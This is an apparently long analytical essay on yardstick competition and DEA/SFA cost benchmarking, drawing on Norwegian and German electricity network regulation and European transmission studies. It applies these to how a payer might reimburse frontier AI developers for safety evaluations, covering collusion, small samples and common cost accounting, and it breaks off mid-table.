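If the regulator can't verify A's cost, it has to pay 15 whether A spends 10 or 15, and A keeps the whole 5 if it spends only 10. Being able to audit A's accounts therefore saves the regulator 2.5 in this example. Even without an audit of A, the regulator needs credible figures for B and C to calculate the norm.

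B and C lose money, but their managers do no worse than if they had cut costs. B's slack is 18 − 12 = 6, which is worth 3 to its managers and so offsets its loss of 3. C's slack likewise offsets its loss.

The regulator has to guess ρ, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If b is even slightly below ρ, managers gain from every dollar they waste, while setting b slightly too high only slightly increases the regulator's payment. For frontier developers, ρ could be high, because a developer that books product work as safety work gets almost a full dollar of value from each dollar of slack. The benchmark share would then have to be close to 1, which would put nearly all the risk of a wrong norm on the developer.

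Agrell and Bogetoft concede that their formula for what managers want is "a stylized caricature" of how organisations make decisions. Doctors who give patients more treatment than the budget allows aren't creating slack in the ordinary sense, and neither are safety researchers who keep testing after the regulator would have stopped. Even a benchmark share of 1 wouldn't make managers cut this extra work if they valued it at more than a dollar per dollar spent.

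The rule can run for many years with little change. Agrell, Bogetoft and Tind (2005), in *DEA and Dynamic Yardstick Competition in Scandinavian Electricity Distribution*, extend it by basing each year's norm on all of the other firms' results to date. A firm that cuts its cost this year doesn't lower its own norm for next year, so it has no reason to hide how far it can cut. The extension assumes that whatever was once possible at a given cost remains possible at that cost. Electricity networks may satisfy that assumption, but an evaluation of a new AI model could need more work than last year's evaluation of a simpler one. A regulator that treated the two evaluations as the same output would then set the norm too low.

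### Different technologies and unmeasured quality

With a best-practice norm, as with Medicare's average, the regulator can mistake harder work for waste. If B's work is harder and B can't spend less than 16, the regulator pays only 14 when B spends 16, so B loses 2 and has no slack to make up for it.

One way to allow for harder work is to count it as a separate output, but this quickly weakens the comparison when there are only a few firms. If B alone does the harder work, no combination of A and C can match its output, so B has no norm. Dropping the assumption of constant returns would have the same effect, because neither A nor C makes as many as 12 units.

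*Balancing Information Rents and Service Differentiation in Utility Regulation* (Bogetoft and Eskesen, 2022) studies a regulator that faces this problem with two utilities whose customers want different services. The more the services differ, the less the regulator can learn about one utility's costs from the other's, and the more rent each utility can collect. The regulator sometimes does best by having both utilities provide the same services, even though their customers want different ones. Refusing to let any utility go bankrupt increases the rents, because a low-cost utility can always pose as a high-cost one that needs the money. A payer for AI safety work could face a similar choice between standard tests that are easy to compare and tests designed for each developer's model.

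The rule also requires measurable outputs, including measurable quality. Agrell and Bogetoft cite the health economist Joseph Newhouse, who argued in 1994 that the difficulty of measuring hospitals' output and quality makes studies of their efficiency doubtful at best. They reply that the problem may be no worse than in some other service industries, and that detailed diagnosis groups help. This modest defence would be weaker for safety evaluations, which have no classification comparable to Medicare's hundreds of diagnosis groups.

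Poor quality does more harm under best practice than under an average, because one undetected bad test is enough to set the norm for every other developer. In the earlier example of a biological weapons test, three developers spent 90 and a fourth spent 40 on written questions. Each careful developer lost about 17 under the average-cost yardstick. Under Bogetoft's rule with constant returns and a share of 0.5, a careful developer's norm is 40, so it receives 65 and loses 25. The developer that cut corners has a norm of 90 and makes a profit of 25.

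The sensitivity to a single firm makes it harder for firms to collude. They can keep an average high if most of them keep their costs up, whereas a best-practice norm stays high only if all of a firm's comparators do, because any one that cuts its costs lowers the norm.

### Luck, errors and stochastic frontier analysis

Agrell and Bogetoft call the risk of mistaking noise for efficiency the most problematic feature of DEA. The firm that looks best may only have been lucky, or its accounts may be wrong. Suppose A spent 14 but booked 4 of it to another budget. Correct accounts would raise B's norm from 12 to 16.8 and C's from 8 to 11.2. B's reimbursement would then rise from 15 to 17.4 and C's from 10 to 11.6, so A's error costs them 4 in total.

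Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) is a statistical method that allows for such noise. Analysts assume that a firm's cost has three parts:

C = f(y) + v + u

Here f(y) is the lowest cost of producing y in normal conditions, v is noise, which can raise or lower a firm's cost, and u is slack, which can only raise it. If the firms' costs spread further above the fitted curve than below it, the analysts attribute the lopsidedness to slack. They may then treat a firm with costs far below the others' as lucky, rather than lowering everyone's norm to that firm's cost.

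To do this, the analysts must choose a shape for f in advance, and usually a probability distribution for v and u as well. If they choose badly, they may set a norm that no firm could reach. They also need enough firms to detect the lopsidedness, and a handful of frontier developers wouldn't be enough. Agrell and Bogetoft recommend statistical methods when the technology is simple and the data are noisy, and DEA when the technology is complicated and the data are good. AI evaluation in 2026 may well combine complicated technology with noisy data, which neither method suits. A newer hybrid called StoNED, which Finland's energy regulator has adopted, combines DEA's flexible shape with an allowance for noise, but it can't make up for a lack of firms either.

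A firm can also challenge a norm set by DEA more easily than one set by SFA. DEA identifies the comparators that determined the norm, so a firm that goes to court can concentrate on showing that those few are unlike it. Under SFA, it has to challenge the whole statistical model. Agrell and Bogetoft observe that this difficulty gives the regulator a strategic advantage, though a regulated firm might call it a lack of transparency.

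DEA can work despite some noise. In earlier work on firms that dislike risk, Bogetoft found that DEA norms still support the best possible contracts if the noise follows certain distributions, or if small disturbances are more likely than large ones and the regulator has data on many firms. The condition about small disturbances is mild, but there are few frontier AI developers from which a regulator could collect data.

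A regulator that doubts its data can also be generous, and Agrell and Bogetoft suggest closing only part of the measured gap at a time. Bogetoft's rule limits how generous the regulator can be. If it lowers the benchmark share below ρ to protect unlucky firms, managers will prefer slack to savings. The regulator could instead keep the share and raise the lump sum, but a lump sum of 3, which would cover B's loss, would also go to A, which is already making a profit.

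### One price list for every firm

The prices that DEA puts on outputs differ from firm to firm. At East hospital, heart and knee operations were each worth 2. Suppose West hospital does 35 heart operations and 5 knee operations. The prices most favorable to it are 2.5 for a heart operation and nothing for a knee operation, which give it a norm of 87.5. A knee operation is then worth 2 at East and nothing at West, and managers at either hospital would have trouble predicting what one more operation would earn.

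*Endogenous system-wide output prices in incentive regulation* (Afsharian, Ahn and colleagues, including Bogetoft, 2024) proposes replacing these individual prices with a single price list for the whole industry. The regulator uses the firms' data to find the prices that cost consumers least in total while keeping every firm willing to take part and giving each a reason to cut costs. Using data on Brazilian electricity transmission companies, the paper concludes that the method is workable and has substantial advantages over Brazil's existing rules.

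They also object that individual prices may lead firms to choose their services strategically. A firm with an unusual mix has few close comparators and so gets a lenient norm, and by moving away from its rivals it also relieves the pressure on them. Over time, the industry could end up with firms of the wrong size doing the wrong mix of work. AI developers paid under the original rule would have a similar reason to favour evaluations that nobody else runs. With a common price list, every developer would be paid the same for a given evaluation. But the list would have to cover the costs of the developer whose mix was hardest to produce at those prices, so developers with easier mixes could collect more rent than before.

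## Norway's yearly cost norm for electricity networks

Norway has used a version of Bogetoft's rule since 2007 to decide how much revenue each electricity network may collect from its customers. The Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE) ran the scheme until 2019, when RME, a regulatory authority inside NVE, took over the rules. RME provisionally set the networks' total allowed revenue for 2026 at 43.5 billion kroner, including 17.6 billion for Statnett, the company that runs the national transmission grid.

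### From a set return to a yearly comparison

In 1991 NVE introduced rate-of-return regulation, under which a network recovers its costs and earns a set return on the capital it invests. Agrell and Bogetoft point out that such schemes share the weakness of other cost-plus payment and also encourage companies to build too much, because companies earn more when they build more. The regulator can refuse to cover wasteful spending, but it has to show that the spending was wasteful.

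In 1997 NVE moved to a revenue cap. It used DEA to estimate how far each company's costs were above best practice, and set the company's revenue several years ahead, assuming it would gradually close the gap. Companies had more than ten years to do so.

A regulator that sets a cap has to predict how fast the industry's productivity will grow, and companies keep the windfall if the prediction is too low. The regulator also tends to consider a company's past profits when it resets the cap, which weakens the company's reason to cut costs. In 2007 NVE began to compare companies' actual costs every year instead. Agrell and Bogetoft, who had developed the benchmarking model for the new scheme, call this a natural next step in imitating a competitive market.

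The companies needed convincing, because a cap told them their income years in advance. But it didn't protect their profit from rising costs. If wages rise and every network's costs go from 100 to 110, a company with a fixed cap of 100 loses 10. Under a yearly comparison, the norm rises with everyone's costs, though with a delay.

### The terms of the formula

Agrell and Bogetoft give the formula as

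R = 0.4C + 0.6C* + IA

This is the earlier payment formula with a benchmark share of 0.6, except that R is now the revenue a company may collect and IA is an addition for new investment. This version may date from about 2010. The share may have been lower at first, since *Rundskriv EMØ 4/2007*, NVE's 2007 circular on mergers, gives examples with both 0.5 and 0.6.

The company's own cost has five parts: operating costs, compensation for power cuts, the value of the electricity lost in the wires, depreciation, and a return on capital at a rate the regulator sets. Because this cost includes the return on capital, a company whose revenue equals its cost makes a normal profit. Take a company with a cost of 100, a norm of 90 and an investment addition of 3. It may collect 40% of its cost, 60% of its norm and the addition, which is 40 + 54 + 3 = 97. Its full cost, including the new investment, is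 103, so its profit is 6 below normal.

The addition is needed because C and C* come from two-year-old accounts, which leave out anything built since. Without it, a new power line would earn nothing for its first two years.

The norm is more generous than Bogetoft's. RME's *Inntektsrammer* (2025), a fact sheet on the revenue caps, defines the norm as what a company's work would cost at average efficiency. If the DEA results implied costs of 30 for an industry that actually spent 40, the regulator would raise the norms until the industry as a whole could recover its 40. DEA therefore determines only how that total is divided among the companies. A company can increase its return only if others' returns fall, which RME describes as a simulated market among monopolies.

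This makes it unlikely that a mistake in the benchmark will bankrupt the whole industry. But, as with an average-cost yardstick, customers still pay for any waste that all the companies share.

### Counting kilometres, customers and snow

The DEA model had eight cost drivers. Five described the network's work (lines, substations, energy delivered, ordinary customers and holiday homes), and three described conditions that make the work harder (forest, snow and coastal climate). The model treated these conditions like outputs, so it compared companies with a lot of forest to others with a lot of forest. The regulator then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, to correct the results for border conditions, local power generation and the number of coastal islands.

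The current model for local networks is simpler. In its letter on the 2026 revenue caps, RME (2025) lists only three outputs: kilometres of high-voltage line, substations and customers. Geography enters only in the second step, through one measure of forest and three indices. One index combines steep ground, deciduous forest, snow that sticks to trees and power fed in by local generators. Another covers salt, coastal wind and the share of the network in water, and the third covers frost, deep or drifting snow and strong wind. With geography out of the DEA step, each company should have more comparators, because they no longer need to have similar weather.

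The regression estimates how much a company's DEA score usually falls when its conditions are harsher than those of its comparators. If a coastal network scores 0.80 against inland comparators, and the regression attributes 0.05 of the shortfall to the coast, the regulator raises the score to 0.85. The correction covers only the difference between the company and its comparators, so a coastal network whose comparators are equally exposed gets no increase for being on the coast.

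The regulator compares each company's 2024 figures with average figures for 2020 to 2024, so one unusually cheap year is less likely to set the norm.

### Raising the benchmark share to 0.7

The formula for 2026 is 0.3 of a company's own cost plus 0.7 of its norm. *Oppsummeringsrapport* (Amundsveen, Heien and colleagues, 2019), the regulator's report on its consultation, explains why the norm's weight rose from 0.6 to 0.7. Networks were about to invest heavily and charge customers more, so the regulator wanted them to build only what was necessary, as cheaply as possible. Eight respondents supported the change and nineteen opposed it.

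Many of the opponents were network companies, which would bear the cost of any error in the norm. They argued that a model never captures a company's true efficiency, that norms had varied a lot from year to year, and that companies in the north systematically got poor results. The regulator kept the higher share but postponed it from 2021 to 2023. Even so, it expected companies to respond immediately, because what they build affects their costs for many years. According to the later fact sheet, 0.6 still applied to the 2023 caps, so the change may have taken effect a year later than planned.

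RME doesn't use a share of 1 because that would require nearly perfect norms. Under Bogetoft's rule, though, a share of 0.7 would be too low, no matter how accurate the norm, if managers valued a krone of slack at more than 0.7 kroner of profit.

### Power cuts as a cost

A network company could lower its costs by neglecting maintenance. To discourage this, the Norwegian regulator estimates what each power cut costs customers and, according to RME's *Economic regulation* (2015), deducts that amount from the revenue the company may collect that year. Two years later, the same amount counts towards the company's costs, both in its own cost base and in the DEA comparison.

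At the 2026 share of 0.3, a company whose power cuts cost customers 10 loses 10 in revenue and gets 3 back two years later. It bears the other 7, as it would for any other cost. If it saves 10 by not clearing trees from its lines, and the resulting power cuts cost customers 15, its total cost rises by 5, so it loses money and also looks less efficient in the comparison.

This works because the company and the regulator know when the power has gone off and have an estimate of what that costs. Whoever pays for AI safety work would have trouble doing the same, because no one may ever learn that a test missed a dangerous capability.

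### Why the data are two years old

The regulator uses 2024 cost data to calculate the norms for 2026, because waiting for same-year data would leave companies unable to close their accounts on time. Agrell and Bogetoft assume that companies report their costs around the middle of the following year and that the regulator then needs at least six months to check the figures and calculate the norms. They concede that this two-year lag makes the yardstick similar to a revenue cap with annual updates.

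The regulator announces provisional caps each November for the following year, so that companies can set their prices. It makes the caps final after that year ends, when it knows the actual inflation, interest rates and power prices. Companies may also collect the difference between their current capital costs and those of two years earlier, so reimbursement of capital costs no longer lags.

The regulator has to forecast operating costs with an inflation index, and the forecasts can be quite inaccurate. In the letter on the 2026 caps, the industry's actual costs for 2024 differed by 674 million kroner, or about 5 per cent, from an estimate made by adjusting its 2022 costs. The letter's figures show actual costs above the estimate, but its text says they were below it. The industry recovers or gives back such differences through later caps, and the regulator adjusts separately for two years'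 interest. RME (2026) found that its index, which tracked prices of services where labour is the main cost, had predicted operating costs poorly, and proposed using ordinary consumer prices instead. The regulator has since changed the method for the 2025 caps (RME, 2026).

### Savings that tighten the next norm

Companies may hold back on cutting costs if they expect the regulator to demand further cuts next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It's a serious problem when the regulator resets a company's revenue cap based on its own past costs.

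Norway bases its yearly cost norm on other companies' costs, so a network company can keep most of what it saves. Under the 2026 formula, a company that permanently cuts its operating costs by 10 a year keeps the full 10 for two years, because its revenue still reflects its old accounts. After that, its yearly revenue falls by 3, and it keeps 7 a year for as long as its savings don't affect its own norm. The two-year lag therefore gives companies a somewhat stronger reason to save.

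The effect remains strong for companies that the regulator can't compare with others. In 2026 it plans to measure seven local networks with fewer than 500 customers, and eighteen small or unusual regional networks, against their own five-year averages. If one of them cuts its yearly costs by 10, its norm falls by about 2 each year, and after five years the norm has fallen by the full 10 and the company no longer gains from the cut. For six others, including five regional networks, the norm equals their own cost, which amounts to cost-plus payment. RME (2022) published a study of ways to include such companies in the comparison, so that their norms would depend less on their own spending.

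The norms for other companies steadily tighten as their rivals cut costs, and these companies can't prevent this by cutting their own costs less. RME regards the pressure as an advantage, since a company that doesn't change how it works falls behind. It is unclear how much Norwegian companies have held back on cutting costs for fear of a tighter norm.

Network companies can also influence the comparison through their depreciation periods. A company that spreads the cost of a power line over 50 years instead of 30 reports a lower cost each year and may become the standard for companies that can't do the same. Opponents of the higher benchmark share raised this problem. The regulator replied that depreciation should reflect how long equipment lasts in local conditions, and that all companies follow the same rules. Honest mistakes can also affect other companies' norms, so the regulator recalculates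 every cap two years later with the known errors corrected.

### When two comparators merge

A merger can lower companies' norms before it changes anything they do. Imagine three networks:

| Network | Kilometres of line | Customers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 400 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Town | 100 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | 250 | 2,500 | 90 |

The rural and town networks each have a norm of 100, because no combination of the other networks can do either one's work for less. If they merge, the new company has 500 kilometres of line, 5,000 customers and a cost of 200. Two copies of the mixed network would do the same work for 180, so the merged company's norm is 180, which is 20 lower than the two separate norms combined. At a benchmark share of 0.6, the merged company loses 12 a year in revenue.

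Economists call this the harmony effect. It may reflect a real opportunity to save, but companies will avoid merging if they lose revenue before they can make the savings. NVE therefore decided to pay merging companies a lump sum equal to the present value of ten years' lost revenue. It calculated that a merger between two dissimilar companies, Austevoll Kraftlag and Alta Kraftlag, would lower their joint norm by about 10 per cent of their costs and require about 34 million kroner in compensation. A merger between Austevoll and a hypothetical company resembling its neighbours would lower the norm by about 2 per cent and require under 4 million. RME (2024) included a legal basis for this compensation in its proposal for new revenue rules.

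A merger also removes comparators. Suppose a second rural network did the same work as the first for 120. Its norm was 100 before the merger. Afterwards, no other company can do that work for less than 120, so its norm rises to 120 and the comparison no longer shows its waste. The merged company can also gain this way if it used to help set the standard. NVE subtracts that gain from the compensation and pays nothing if the gain is larger than the harmony effect. Agrell and Bogetoft advise regulators to weigh a merger's savings against the loss of information. If two of four AI developers merged, each remaining company would have only two comparators.

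### Costs, quality and investment since 2007

Despite Norway's long experience with the cost norm, evidence of its results is limited. Some respondents to the 2019 consultation said that the gap between efficient and inefficient companies had narrowed over ten years and that merged companies had become able to cut their costs. They were arguing against stronger incentives, so they had a reason to say that the existing ones worked. The gap could have narrowed because the worst companies improved or because the model changed, and a narrower gap doesn't show that the industry's total costs fell.

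Poudineh and Jamasb, who studied 129 Norwegian distribution companies from 2004 to 2010, write that benchmarking has often improved efficiency and service quality in the many countries that use it. They also report growing concern about whether networks invest enough in maintaining and modernising their equipment. A new line raises a company's costs immediately, but some of its benefits, such as room for future demand, may not count as output for years. RME has since proposed extra compensation for projects that take a long time to build, saying that companies might otherwise not earn a reasonable return on them.

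### Two-year-old data for AI safety work

Power lines last for decades, and the work of running them changes little in two years, so Norway can use two-year-old accounts and expect errors of a few per cent. Methods of testing AI models can change within months. Suppose a careful test for help with biological weapons cost 90 in 2024, but testing a more capable model in 2026 takes twice as much expert time and costs 180. Under Norway's method, the developer's own cost and its norm would both come from 2024, so it would receive 90 plus inflation and lose almost half of what it spent, unless it ran the old test instead. If new software had instead cut the 2026 cost to 45, the payer would pay about twice what the work cost. For a test invented in 2026, there would be no 2024 figure to use.

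Norway can correct its errors later because the same companies keep doing much the same work. An AI developer that received too little in 2026 might receive more in 2028, but that payment would be for different tests with different costs. A payer could instead make provisional payments and settle them once it had every developer's figures for the same year, but developers would then wait a year or more to learn their final payment. Quarterly reports would shorten the wait, but the payer would still need time to check them. Norway's regulator needs at least six months to check its data, even though they are mostly counts of customers, substations and kilometres of line.

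## Germany's safeguards and the benchmarking of Europe's transmission operators

Norwegian network companies objected that no model captures a company's true efficiency. When Germany began benchmarking its local electricity and gas networks in 2009, its law protected companies against such errors. Each company received the best of several scores, and inefficient companies had ten years to catch up. Customers paid for these safeguards, and the regulator has recently reduced them.

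Before 2005, Germany had no network regulator and relied on competition law. An act passed that year led to regulation by the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, and required cost targets that an efficient company could meet and beat. Agrell and Bogetoft, who helped develop the German models, describe trials on more than 800 distribution companies in each sector, with about 250 variables for each company. The government then put the technical rules in an ordinance, including a minimum list of cost drivers, a level of detail that few countries put in law. Agrell and Bogetoft think it did so partly to protect the industry from extreme results.

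### The best of four scores

The regulator calculated each company's efficiency with both DEA and SFA, and ran each method twice with different measures of capital cost. One run used book values from the company's accounts, which can make an old network look cheap because the company has already written off much of it. The other used a standardised yearly cost based on what the equipment would cost to replace. Suppose a company that spends 100 gets these scores:

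| Method | Book values | Standardised capital costs |
|---|---|---|
| DEA | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SFA | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The regulator used the highest score, 0.95, so it treated 95 of the company's 100 in costs as efficient. If the company's true efficiency was 0.90, customers kept paying for 5 of waste. Even if each method is right on average, the highest of four scores will usually be too high, because it tends to have the most favourable error. The ordinance also set a minimum score of 0.60.

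A company with unusually low costs could still lower everyone else's scores, so the ordinance required two outlier tests. If a company was an outlier under either test, the regulator had to exclude it when calculating the other companies' scores.

One test measures how much the other companies' scores improve when the regulator leaves the suspect company out. The regulator squares each of the other companies' shortfalls from 1, sums the squares, and divides the sum without the suspect by the sum with it. If the others each score 0.80 with the suspect and 0.95 without it, each squared shortfall drops from 0.04 to 0.0025, and the ratio is about 0.06. A ratio so far below 1 suggests that the suspect is setting the standard for the others.

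The second test uses the super-efficiency score, which compares a company with the others only. The regulator excludes a company whose score is above

q₇₅ + 1.5(q₇₅ − q₂₅)

where a quarter of the companies score below q₂₅ and a quarter score above q₇₅. If those values are 0.85 and 1.05, the limit is 1.35. A company with a score of 1.5 would then no longer influence the norms. In practice, only this test made much difference.

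Companies also had time to adjust. Each company's revenue cap initially covered its inefficient costs as well as its efficient ones, and the regulator removed the inefficient part over two five-year periods. A company with a cost of 100 and a score of 0.95 had to save 5 over ten years, or about 0.5 a year if the allowance fell evenly. The comparison excluded costs that a company couldn't control, such as concession fees.

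### What the caution cost customers

The final model for electricity distributors gave these results, according to Agrell and Bogetoft:

| Scores used | Mean | Lowest | Companies scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of DEA and SFA, book values | 0.898 | 0.729 | 40 |
| Better of DEA and SFA, standardised capital costs | 0.920 | 0.795 | 43 |
| Best of four | 0.922 | 0.795 | 49 |

The floor of 0.60 made no difference, because no company scored close to it. Using the best of four scores instead of the better of the two standardised scores raised the mean by only 0.002, though it gave six more companies a perfect score. The full effect of caution is larger than 0.002, since even the first two rows use the better of two methods.

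Agrell and Bogetoft use the model to forecast potential savings of about 0.4 billion euros, but do not say over what period. They acknowledge that very few studies have measured how benchmark-based regulation has affected costs.

They concede that customers pay for the bias in the companies' favour, but argue that customers could lose more from power cuts if regulation were too harsh. This argument is weaker where the regulator can penalise power cuts directly, and the German formula allowed the regulator to adjust revenue for reliability. The argument would be stronger for AI safety work, where poor quality is harder to detect.

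The ordinance's use of several methods has also drawn criticism. The Finnish regulator used to average DEA and SFA scores, which the economist Timo Kuosmanen called "naive model averaging" because the two methods rest on conflicting assumptions. Agrell and Bogetoft reply that a regulator has no reason to pick one method while specialists can't agree on which is better. They also think that having to make a model work under both methods disciplines model builders, since a large gap between the scores can indicate that the model has left something out.

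### The regulator loosens the safeguards

By the fourth regulatory period, the average electricity distributor had little room left to cut costs. Trinkner, Stritt and colleagues (2024) put mean efficiency at 95.9 per cent in a draft report for the regulator. The average was higher than before, but this doesn't prove that companies had improved, because the cost drivers in the model had changed.

The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, thought the scores were too generous. Its *Hintergrundpapier zum NEST-Prozess* (2025), a background paper on reforming network regulation, argues that the best-of-four rule has no scientific basis and amounts to "worst-of-four" for the people who pay network charges. It adds that a selection of electricity distributors earned an average return on equity of about 14 per cent in 2024, well above the regulated rate. Three industry associations, BDEW, VKU and GEODE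 (2025), wanted to keep the rule, the floor and the gradual catch-up. They argued that an efficient company should be able to score 100 per cent under every calculation.

In December 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) replaced the best of four scores with the better of two averages, one for each way of measuring capital costs. The company in the earlier example would average 0.885 on book values and 0.915 on standardised costs, so its score would fall from 0.95 to 0.915. The regulator also shortened the time allowed for removing inefficiency from five years to three, after an earlier cut from ten to five. The company would have to save 8.5 in three years, or about 2.8 a year, compared with 1 a year under the old rules. A guaranteed minimum score remains.

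The change was possible partly because an ordinance no longer protected the safeguards. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the independent regulator had to set such rules itself. The old ordinances expire at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, according to SMARD, the regulator's energy market website, so the new rules have no results yet. They are part of a package that the regulator expects to raise electricity distributors' revenue by 1.4 per cent, mostly to help them invest.

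Companies also disputed who should be in the comparison. BDEW (2025) published an analysis by the consultancy Polynomics of how adding network operators would affect the results. In theory, companies had reason to worry, because under DEA an extra comparator can lower another company's norm but never raise it. The regulator replied that companies would not systematically lose out, because it adjusts the model whenever the group changes.

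### Comparing one company per country

Transmission operators run the high-voltage grids that carry electricity across a country. Most countries have only one, so a regulator that wants to compare its operator's costs has to look abroad. European energy regulators have organised joint studies since 2003. Nineteen of 28 countries took part in the 2012 study, which still left too few companies for statistics alone to correct for all the differences between them. According to Agrell and Bogetoft, who worked on it, much of the effort went into deciding which costs to compare.

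They divided a transmission operator's work into seven activities and compared only those that companies do in similar ways and can control. They kept construction, maintenance and administration. They left out planning because an operator pays its planners now for lines that it may build years later, so one that plans a lot would look wasteful. They also left out system operation (keeping supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, partly by paying for reserve power) because European countries still had different rules on reserves in 2015. They excluded running electricity markets because it also depends on national rules, and financing the grid because its cost depends heavily on a country's credit rating. The study therefore treated each operator as a company that only owned and looked after wires.

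The remaining costs still weren't comparable, because companies wrote off equipment over different periods. The study replaced their depreciation with a standard yearly charge for each investment:

yearly charge = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ)

Here I is what the company invested, r is a common interest rate of 4.36 per cent and T is a standard lifetime for that kind of equipment. A line that cost €100 million and lasts 40 years gets a charge of about €5.3 million a year. In ordinary accounts, with the same interest rate and equal yearly depreciation, the line would cost about €6.9 million in its first year and €3.7 million in its thirtieth. On that basis, an operator with old lines would look much more efficient than one with new lines, even if both had paid the same for them. *Yardstick competition* lists the difficulty of adjusting for past investment as one of the method's main practical obstacles.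 The 2012 study also adjusted for inflation, exchange rates and differences in wages.

Output was harder to measure. The study measured it by the equipment in each operator's grid rather than by the electricity transported. Counting only electricity would have made the operator with the smallest grid for its volume the standard, even though a small grid may be less able to cope with a failure. Engineers produced 2,169 weights for equipment of different types and sizes, and the analysts used them to add up each company's lines, cables and transformers. The analysts also allowed for densely populated areas and for lines that have to bend around obstacles.

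If a benchmark counts the grid as output, an operator gets credit for building a line nobody needs but none for finding a way to avoid building it. Agrell and Bogetoft call the risk of needless building highly hypothetical because returns on transmission investment were reported to be low. Their argument depends on the return the regulator allows, which can change. A payer for AI safety would face a similar problem if it counted monitoring systems as output, because developers could look more efficient by installing monitors that catch nothing.

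### The argument about small samples

The economist Gert Brunekreeft questioned the stability and reliability of these international comparisons in 2013. *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005), an article by the British economics consultancy Oxera, warns that regulators can mistake bad data or local conditions for inefficiency. If four equally efficient companies happen to report costs of 92, 98, 103 and 107 for the same work, a best-practice norm requires the other three to cut their costs to 92. Averaging would reduce the lucky company's effect, but one unusual figure among four still moves an average a long way.

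The 2012 study had 102 observations, from annual figures for 2007 to 2011. Five years of data for one operator help to show whether a result is a fluke, but not how a differently organised operator would perform. Two models also fitted the data almost equally well. The one that the analysts rejected explained about 92 per cent of the variation in costs, but it implied that an operator with a higher peak load should have lower costs. They chose the other partly because this implication made no sense. Their decision was reasonable, but they couldn't have made it from the data alone, without engineering judgement.

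Agrell and Bogetoft defend the work on several grounds. Findings from the earlier studies held up in several appeals against regulators' decisions. The 2012 analysts applied the German outlier tests, which identified three companies, and limited the weight DEA could put on each output so that no operator could look efficient by relying on a minor one. Adjusting for inflation with producer prices instead of consumer prices lowered average efficiency only from 86 to 84 per cent. This last result is less reassuring for an individual operator, because individual scores can change much more than the average. Agrell and Bogetoft also had a stake in the result because they helped design the method.

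Most regulators use the international results only as supplementary information, which limits the harm from a wrong score. Oxera likewise advises giving a comparison less weight when there are few companies. It also describes how British regulators sought to increase the number of useful comparisons by narrowing what they compared. Ofwat, the water regulator, considered comparing individual sewage works instead of whole companies. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, compared BT with American telephone companies after removing emergency calls and data networks from the costs.

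Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has concluded that benchmarking the total costs of the country's four electricity transmission operators is not workable for now. Its *Key elements for the determination of a regulatory framework* (2025) explains that four operators are too few for a national comparison, and that confidentiality rules prevent the regulator from using the international one. The operators' costs are also changing fast, since they need to invest about €320 billion by 2045. The regulator proposed annual cost-plus payment, with audits and comparisons limited to parts of their costs.

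bne's *Neuer Regulierungsrahmen der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber* (2026), a response from an energy trade association, accepts that four operators are hard to benchmark but warns that cost-plus payment gives them little reason to refuse overpriced offers from suppliers. The regulator has yet to show how far partial comparisons would prevent this. They were on the agenda of an expert meeting in September 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Expertenaustausch zum Thema „Effizienzinstrumente und Beschleunigungsanreiz“* (2026).

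Germany still plans to benchmark its gas transmission companies. Their association, FNB Gas, lists twelve members in its *Stellungnahme zur Festlegung der Methode zur Durchführung der Effizienzvergleiche* (2025). Gas companies also face much smaller investments than electricity operators, so the different treatment doesn't mean that twelve companies are enough. But the number of frontier AI developers is closer to four than to twelve, and their costs are changing at least as fast as those of electricity grids.

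### Agreeing to keep costs high

Companies in a small group can also influence the benchmark deliberately. Suppose four developers can each do a set of evaluations for $70, and the payer gives each one the average of what the other three spent. Their managers value a dollar of slack at 50 cents. If all four let their costs rise to $100, each is paid $100, which includes $30 of slack that its managers value at $15.

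| What the developers do | One developer's payment | Its cost | Its profit | Value of its slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spend 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| It spends 70, the others 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All spend 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a single year, each developer does better by cutting its costs, whatever the others do, so the agreement falls apart. Over many years, the others can respond to a developer that breaks the agreement by cutting their own costs, which leaves it with nothing after the first year. If δ (delta) is what a dollar next year is worth today, keeping the agreement pays when

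15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 30

or when δ is at least 0.5. Most companies value next year's dollar at far more than 50 cents, so the agreement could last. The number of developers doesn't appear in the condition. More developers would make an agreement harder to reach and to police, but if they are identical, each one's temptation to break it stays the same.

Publishing costs quickly makes collusion easier, because developers find out sooner when one of them breaks the agreement. If they needed two years to notice and respond, the developer that broke it would collect 30 twice, and the agreement would hold only if δ were at least about 0.71. Most companies would still meet that condition, so delaying publication is weak protection against collusion on its own.

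A developer that stays out of the agreement is a better safeguard, particularly under a best-practice norm. Suppose three developers in the agreement spend 100 each and a fourth, outside it, spends 70. Under the average-cost yardstick, each of the three receives 90. Each loses 10 but has slack worth 15, so the agreement is still profitable. Under a best-practice norm with a benchmark share of 1, each receives 70 and loses 30, which is more than its slack is worth.

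Germany's second outlier test could remove this protection, because it is meant for hundreds of companies and can't distinguish an honest developer from a data error when there are only four. The honest developer's super-efficiency score is 100/70, or about 1.43, while the others score 0.70. With so few scores, the limit depends on how the regulator calculates quartiles. One common method gives about 1.16, which would exclude the honest developer from the others' norms, and another gives about 1.61, which would keep it in.

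Developers could have the same effect without an agreement. Oxera points out that where one company's figures can change everyone's target, companies may have less reason to cut costs or share information. Cost data alone may not show why spending has risen. In the transmission study, the companies that set the standard increased their spending on average between 2007 and 2011, and operators and regulators discussed the reasons for the slowdown. Higher spending alone isn't evidence of collusion, but collusion could produce the same pattern.

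Unlike local electricity networks, AI developers compete with one another for customers, which gives them an extra reason to break an agreement. A developer that cuts its costs under a best-practice norm also makes its rivals lose money.

### Common accounts for AI safety costs

When a payer compares four developers, its rules for recording costs would probably matter more than its choice between an average, DEA and SFA. Suppose all four run the same evaluation with the same amount of computing. One owns its chips and records 20 for electricity, while the others each record 50, the price of renting the chips. The first spends 40 on staff, and the others spend 38, 40 and 42.

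| Norm for the developer with staff costs of 42 | Each developer's own accounts | Computing at 50 for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the others | 79.3 | 89.3 |
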